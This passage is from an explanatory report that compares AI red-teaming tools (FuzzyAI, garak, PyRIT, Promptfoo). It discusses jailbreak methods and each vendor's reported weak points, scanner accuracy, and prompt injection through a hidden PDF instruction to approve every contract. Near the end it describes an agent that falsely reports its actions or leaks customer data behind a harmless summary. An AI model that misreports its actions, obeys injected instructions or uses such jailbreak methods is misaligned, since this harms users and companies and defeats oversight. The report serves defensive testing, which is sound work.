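| Total | 1,000 | 140 |

The tool would report an attack success rate of 14 percent when the true rate is 5 percent, and only 45 of the 140 flags, about a third, would be right. If half the responses were harmful, the same classifier would report 50 percent, and nine in ten of its flags would be right. A tester who knows both error rates can correct the total by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported rate and dividing by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate:

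(0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

The correction gives the true rate but does not identify which flags are wrong. This classifier would flag 10 percent of the answers from a model that never gave a harmful one, so a tool that relied on it alone would eventually report a jailbreak for every model. CyberArk has not said whether a person checked the results behind its December claim.

### Whether each company's models have their own weakness

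Shimony told Nelson that FuzzyAI had found a characteristic weakness in each developer's models. OpenAI's models could be manipulated with ordinary language. Meta's Llama models were resistant to that but could be manipulated with harmful words drawn in ASCII art, which did not work on OpenAI's models or Claude. Claude was weak on coding tasks because it was strongly inclined to help with programming and did not recognise when a program could do harm.

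Published experiments on older models fit this claim poorly. Jiang and colleagues found that Llama 2 was the most resistant of five models to ASCII art, and that their attack worked on Claude 2 about half the time. Zeng and colleagues found that persuasive rewording worked as often on Llama 2 as on GPT-4. The models had changed by 2025, so Shimony may have been right about the versions he tested, but he didn't give version numbers or success rates.

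His broader point, that different models need different attacks, has better support. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that the most effective attack varied even among one company's models. A single persuasive prompt, without retries, succeeded in 7.63 percent of attempts on Fable 5.1, 3.00 percent on Opus 4.8 and 0.42 percent on Fable 5. An attack described as "Claude's weakness" may therefore not work as well on the next Claude model.

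### CyberArk's advice on defence

Shimony and Dvash recommend guardrails on both a model's prompts and its responses. They estimate that each guardrail adds about a second, so one on the prompts and one on the responses would add about two seconds if they ran one after the other. They say developers can reduce the delay but don't explain how, and they give no measurements to support the estimate. A small classifier can be much faster than a large language model, so the delay depends on which guardrails the developer installs.

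Shimony told Nelson that o3-mini could be improved slowly, by training it on more of the malicious prompts that got past its safeguards, or quickly, with a better classifier for incoming prompts. He thought such a classifier would stop roughly 95 percent of jailbreaks. He said his own request was so plainly harmful that even a naive filter could have caught it.

Nothing in Nelson's account supports the 95 percent figure, and it looks optimistic for attacks designed to get past filters, such as Crescendo, in which each of the user's messages can look harmless. False alarms are also a problem. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is malicious, and a filter catches 95 percent of those but wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others. About ten of every eleven prompts it blocks will be legitimate. Shimony also named Claude as a model that does better with classifiers, but in the same interview he called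 it very easy to use for writing malware.

CyberArk's main warning to businesses is about applications connected to other systems. Shimony and Dvash describe a model that wrongly accepts a user as an administrator and exposes the company's data. None of the published demonstrations shows this. In each one, the model only produces forbidden text, and a filter that looks for such text might miss a customer record sent to the wrong person.

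### Independent tests

No one outside CyberArk appears to have published a test that used FuzzyAI to measure how well 2026 or older models resist jailbreaks. The claim that FuzzyAI works on every major model therefore rests on CyberArk's own statements and a few demonstrations.

The 2026 study of Claude models reports the kind of detail that CyberArk left out. It gives the number of attempts for each type of attack and counts a jailbreak only when at least four of five automated judges agree. In the study, attacks that applied fixed alterations almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Persuasion and methods that adapt to the target's responses produced 94 percent of the confirmed jailbreaks on Opus 4.8 and 97 percent on Fable 5. Most of FuzzyAI's methods make fixed alterations, so on recent models like these a tester would probably learn more from PAIR, Crescendo and the taxonomy method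 than from the others.

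## How FuzzyAI compares with garak, PyRIT and other tools

Several free programs do much the same job as FuzzyAI. The closest are NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT. All three send prompts to a target and evaluate the responses, but they differ in how much the tester has to supply and in what counts as a failure.

### How garak and PyRIT work

garak is a scanner. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the project's README as of 5 December 2026, it has more than 190 probes. Each probe sends prompts designed to bring out one kind of failure. A generator connects garak to the target, as FuzzyAI's "models" component does, and a detector does the work of a classifier. Optional "buffs" encode, paraphrase or translate the prompts before garak sends them. A harness runs the probes with their detectors, and an evaluator turns the verdicts into scores.

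FuzzyAI needs a forbidden request to start from, whereas garak's probes include their own prompts. Each probe also has a list of recommended detectors. The choice of detector matters because garak tests for much more than jailbreaks. A harmfulness classifier might well miss failures such as reciting private data or recommending a software package that doesn't exist.

By default, garak collects five responses to each prompt and reports how many were acceptable, so a score of 840 out of 840 would come from 168 prompts. In one of the README's examples, ChatGPT fails far more of the encoded-text tests than an older GPT-3 model does. NVIDIA doesn't explain why, but a model can't answer an encoded request unless it can decode it, so a more capable model may be easier to attack this way.

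PyRIT is more modular, and Microsoft compares its parts to Lego bricks. A dataset supplies the requests. Converters alter them, and a tester can stack several, for example by translating a request and then placing the text on an image. The target is whatever receives the prompt, and a scorer judges the result. An "attack" coordinates these parts and can use the scorer's feedback to decide what to send next. A memory component stores the conversations. FuzzyAI's attack methods combine the roles of PyRIT's attacks and converters, which makes them easier to run but harder to recombine.

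| | FuzzyAI | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | CyberArk, now owned by Palo Alto Networks | NVIDIA | Microsoft |
| Last code change, as of 9 November 2026 | 6 February 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Risks tested | Mainly jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leaks, false information and others | Depends on the requests and scorers chosen |
| Attacks | Mostly fixed, some adaptive | Fixed and adaptive | Fixed and adaptive |
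| Multi-turn conversations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs other than text | None | Images and audio | Images, audio, video and files |
| Scoring | The tester picks a classifier | Detectors matched to each probe | Yes/no, graded, by category or custom |
| Results | Responses, verdicts and attack details | Scores by probe, which the tester can group by type of risk | Searchable records, but no finished report |
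| Agents that use tools | No dedicated tests | A dedicated probe module | Tests of what the agent writes, not what it does |

FuzzyAI's last change came five days before Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of CyberArk, and nine months later it had not changed again. garak and PyRIT both had new releases that autumn. These dates come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which compares 16 products. Testers can add new models and attacks to FuzzyAI by hand, but garak and PyRIT users get much of this work done for them.

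Promptfoo is for developers who want to test an application as they build it. They describe the application and the tests in a configuration file, and the program generates attacks to match. Ian Webster, one of Promptfoo's founders, presents this as its main advantage. In *Promptfoo vs Garak*, he calls garak's attacks static, but garak's current README also lists adaptive probes.

OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, one of the most popular tools for testing language models, and would keep developing the open-source version. The purchase had gone through by November, so OpenAI now owns a tool that tests its own models. Nothing suggests that the tool favours them, and outsiders can check because its code is public.

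### Does FuzzyAI find unknown weaknesses?

Promptfoo's *Top Open Source AI Red-Teaming and Fuzzing Tools in 2025* describes FuzzyAI as a tool for "discovering unknown vulnerabilities through algorithmic variation", in contrast to PyRIT's targeted attacks and garak's probes. Promptfoo discloses in the article that it is a competitor, but its description of FuzzyAI here is generous.

FuzzyAI's catalogue doesn't fit the description well. The July 2026 copy of CyberArk's README cites research papers for ten of the 17 attack methods. For three more, it cites a company's research page, a blog post and a public code repository. Only four have no citation, including one that adds "please" to a request. PyRIT also includes Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking, so the contrast with it is weak too.

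The description is partly right, though. PAIR and the genetic method can produce prompts that nobody has written before, and any known method can expose a weakness that a product's owner didn't know about. But testers who want a new type of attack will have to invent it themselves, whether they use FuzzyAI or any of its rivals.

### What happened when researchers compared scanners

The most detailed comparison of such tools predates FuzzyAI's release by two months and doesn't include it. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu (2024) tested garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval, which concentrates on insecure code. They ran about 5,000 prompts against four models and evaluated the responses with each scanner's own classifier. They also labelled 1,045 attacks and responses by hand to check the classifiers'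 results.

garak had by far the widest coverage. It supplied nearly 4,000 of the prompts and covered four of the five categories of attack, missing only multi-turn conversations. However, 72 percent of its prompts belonged to a single category, which mostly invites the model to continue biased or abusive text. A large number of prompts is therefore no guarantee of variety.

The results for jailbreaks show how much depends on the scanner. These are the shares of prompts that each scanner counted as successful:

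| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

GPT-4o looks fairly safe in tests with Giskard and PyRIT, but fails about half the time in tests with the other two scanners. The weakest model was Command R in three of the scanners and Mistral Small in PyRIT. PyRIT's multi-turn attack succeeded against GPT-4o 45 percent of the time, five times as often as its single prompts, though that test had only 20 prompts.

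Brokman and colleagues conclude that garak's attacks were the most effective. Their evidence can't fully support this, because the success rates come from the scanners' own classifiers, and the study's other main finding is that those classifiers are unreliable. Garak's detectors had an error rate of up to 37 percent when identifying successful attacks. The researchers also had to build some of the PyRIT and Giskard attacks themselves from the projects' instructions, so another team might have got different results.

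Some errors were simple. One classifier treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal in a response offering to produce unethical content. Another missed a jailbreak because the response lacked a colon. Classifiers built on language models made odder mistakes. PyRIT's scorer detected the harmful part of one response but rated the whole response safe because it also contained a refusal. Giskard's classifier failed a model that had correctly refused to help with hacking, because the refusal didn't tell users how to report problems, a requirement that Giskard had generated itself.

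The study found PyRIT's scorers the most reliable, but this ranking is doubtful. Some of PyRIT's published margins of error are as low as 0.01 percent, yet a single mistake among the 120 single-prompt attacks the researchers labelled would be an error of 0.8 percent. The researchers also left out responses that were hard to classify, which probably made every scanner look more accurate than it would be in real use.

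All four tools have changed since 2024, so the figures are out of date. The researchers' main recommendation still holds: a scanner shouldn't claim to test for a weakness unless its classifier reaches a set accuracy for it. Nobody appears to have published such accuracy figures for FuzzyAI.

No one appears to have published a head-to-head test that includes FuzzyAI. Agent Security Index lists it next to garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo but compares only facts such as licences and release dates. A fair test would give every tool the same requests, target model and number of attempts, and judge all the responses with one classifier checked against human labels. Brokman and colleagues used a different classifier for each tool, which makes it hard to tell strong attacks from lenient judging.

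### How much work the tools take

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, argue that the main problem with existing tools is how much labour they require. A PyRIT user has to know which attacks suit the target, how to set up each converter and how to combine them. garak needs command-line settings, and Promptfoo needs configuration files. If an attack fails, the tester has to build another. Someone also has to sort the results and write the report. They estimate that this work takes weeks per assessment.

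Its proposed solution is an AI agent that takes instructions in plain English, chooses from more than 45 attacks, writes and runs the code, and summarises the results. The researchers tried it on Meta's Llama Scout with 68 harmful goals and three types of attack (including Crescendo), using four ways of disguising the request as well as no disguise. The agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours, and nobody wrote any code by hand.

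The paper's headline success rate of 85 percent is misleading. It comes from 573 "findings" in 674 attacks, but the judge classed only 401 attacks (59.5 percent) as full jailbreaks, with 20 as partial and 253 as refusals. At least 152 findings must therefore have been refusals, and the system also rated 152 findings "low" in severity. The same model wrote the attacks and judged the responses, which is another reason for caution.

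The claim about saving weeks is also untested. The researchers timed their agent but not a person doing the same job with PyRIT or garak, and they acknowledge that they didn't compare the agent's choices with an expert's. They base their estimate that a full assessment would take days on their company's own experience.

All three work for that company, Dreadnode, which sells the platform the agent runs on. Otto (2026) reported in November, in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, that the security company CrowdStrike had agreed to buy Dreadnode. However, Dheekonda also co-wrote Microsoft's paper on PyRIT, so he knows the tool he is criticising.

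The Cloud Security Alliance, which has no rival product, supports part of the complaint. Its *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint project with the security group OWASP, found that PyRIT is hard for beginners and needs an expert to direct it. Many models refuse to write attack prompts, so the expert also has to spend time finding auxiliary models that will. FuzzyAI users can run into the same problem with PAIR or the taxonomy method, but otherwise the program needs little setup, and most of the work is reading the responses.

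### Which tool suits which job

FuzzyAI suits a tester who has a list of requests that a model must refuse and wants to see quickly whether well-known ways of disguising those requests get past the model's safeguards. It's also convenient for trying less common methods such as ArtPrompt and WordGame. Its age is a drawback for testing new models, and its focus is too narrow for anyone who also needs to check for data leaks or false information.

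For a broad routine check, garak is the better choice. It also works with NVIDIA's guardrail software, so a team can run the same probes with and without the guardrails and compare the results. This helps distinguish the model's own refusals from the guardrails' blocks, which is often impossible with FuzzyAI.

PyRIT best suits security teams with programmers who want to design their own attacks, especially long conversations or attacks that use images and files. Microsoft has added a graphical interface for people who want to attack a system by hand. Promptfoo is best suited to a development team's automatic checks. Webster, in *Promptfoo vs PyRIT*, says it comes with ready-made tests for document search, access control and misuse of tools, all of which PyRIT users have to set up themselves. This is the vendor's own comparison, and it doesn't measure how well the tests work.

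A team can sensibly use more than one of these tools, for example by scanning with garak and then investigating the weak points with PyRIT.

### What a jailbreak test of a model leaves out

Many companies now connect models to documents, databases and tools, and then the worst failures may involve no forbidden text at all.

In Shimony and Dvash's example, a contract-review program reads a PDF containing a hidden instruction to approve everything. A model that resists every attack in FuzzyAI could still follow that instruction, because approving contracts is its job. To test for this, someone has to give the program such a document to review in the normal way and check whether it approves the contract.

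PyRIT can plant instructions in a document for the system being tested to read later. Microsoft notes that a PyRIT target doesn't have to be a model, so an attack can place the document in a storage account. garak has probes for instructions hidden in other text. FuzzyAI's ASCII smuggling method tests whether a model follows invisible instructions, but FuzzyAI has no method like PyRIT's for placing them in a company's files.

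The Cloud Security Alliance found that PyRIT evaluates what an agent writes but doesn't record which tools it used. The text can be misleading, because an agent may claim to have deleted a file when it has no means of doing so, or send a customer's data to a stranger and then reply with a harmless summary. FuzzyAI has the same limitation when it tests an application through a REST API, because its classifier receives only the response.

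Permissions raise a similar problem. Some of the Alliance's suggested tests tell a model that it has been promoted to administrator and then ask it for restricted information. A model that complies accepts false claims too readily, but that doesn't show that the company's systems would give it the information. A well-designed system gives the model only the access that the current user has, whatever role the prompt assigns it. A successful jailbreak may then do little damage, whereas a model with too much access could do a great deal even if its jailbreak rate is very low.

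The Alliance estimates PyRIT's support for testing agents' written responses at 80 percent and for testing the whole system at 40 percent, but it doesn't explain how it got these figures. It also calls PyRIT's parts by names that Microsoft has since changed, so some of its criticisms may be out of date.

A fuller test would use a copy of the whole application, with invented customer records and accounts at different access levels. After each attack, the tester would check the tool logs and the database as well as the response. Any of these programs could send the attacks, but the tester would usually have to write the checks, since only the company knows which actions its system should never take.
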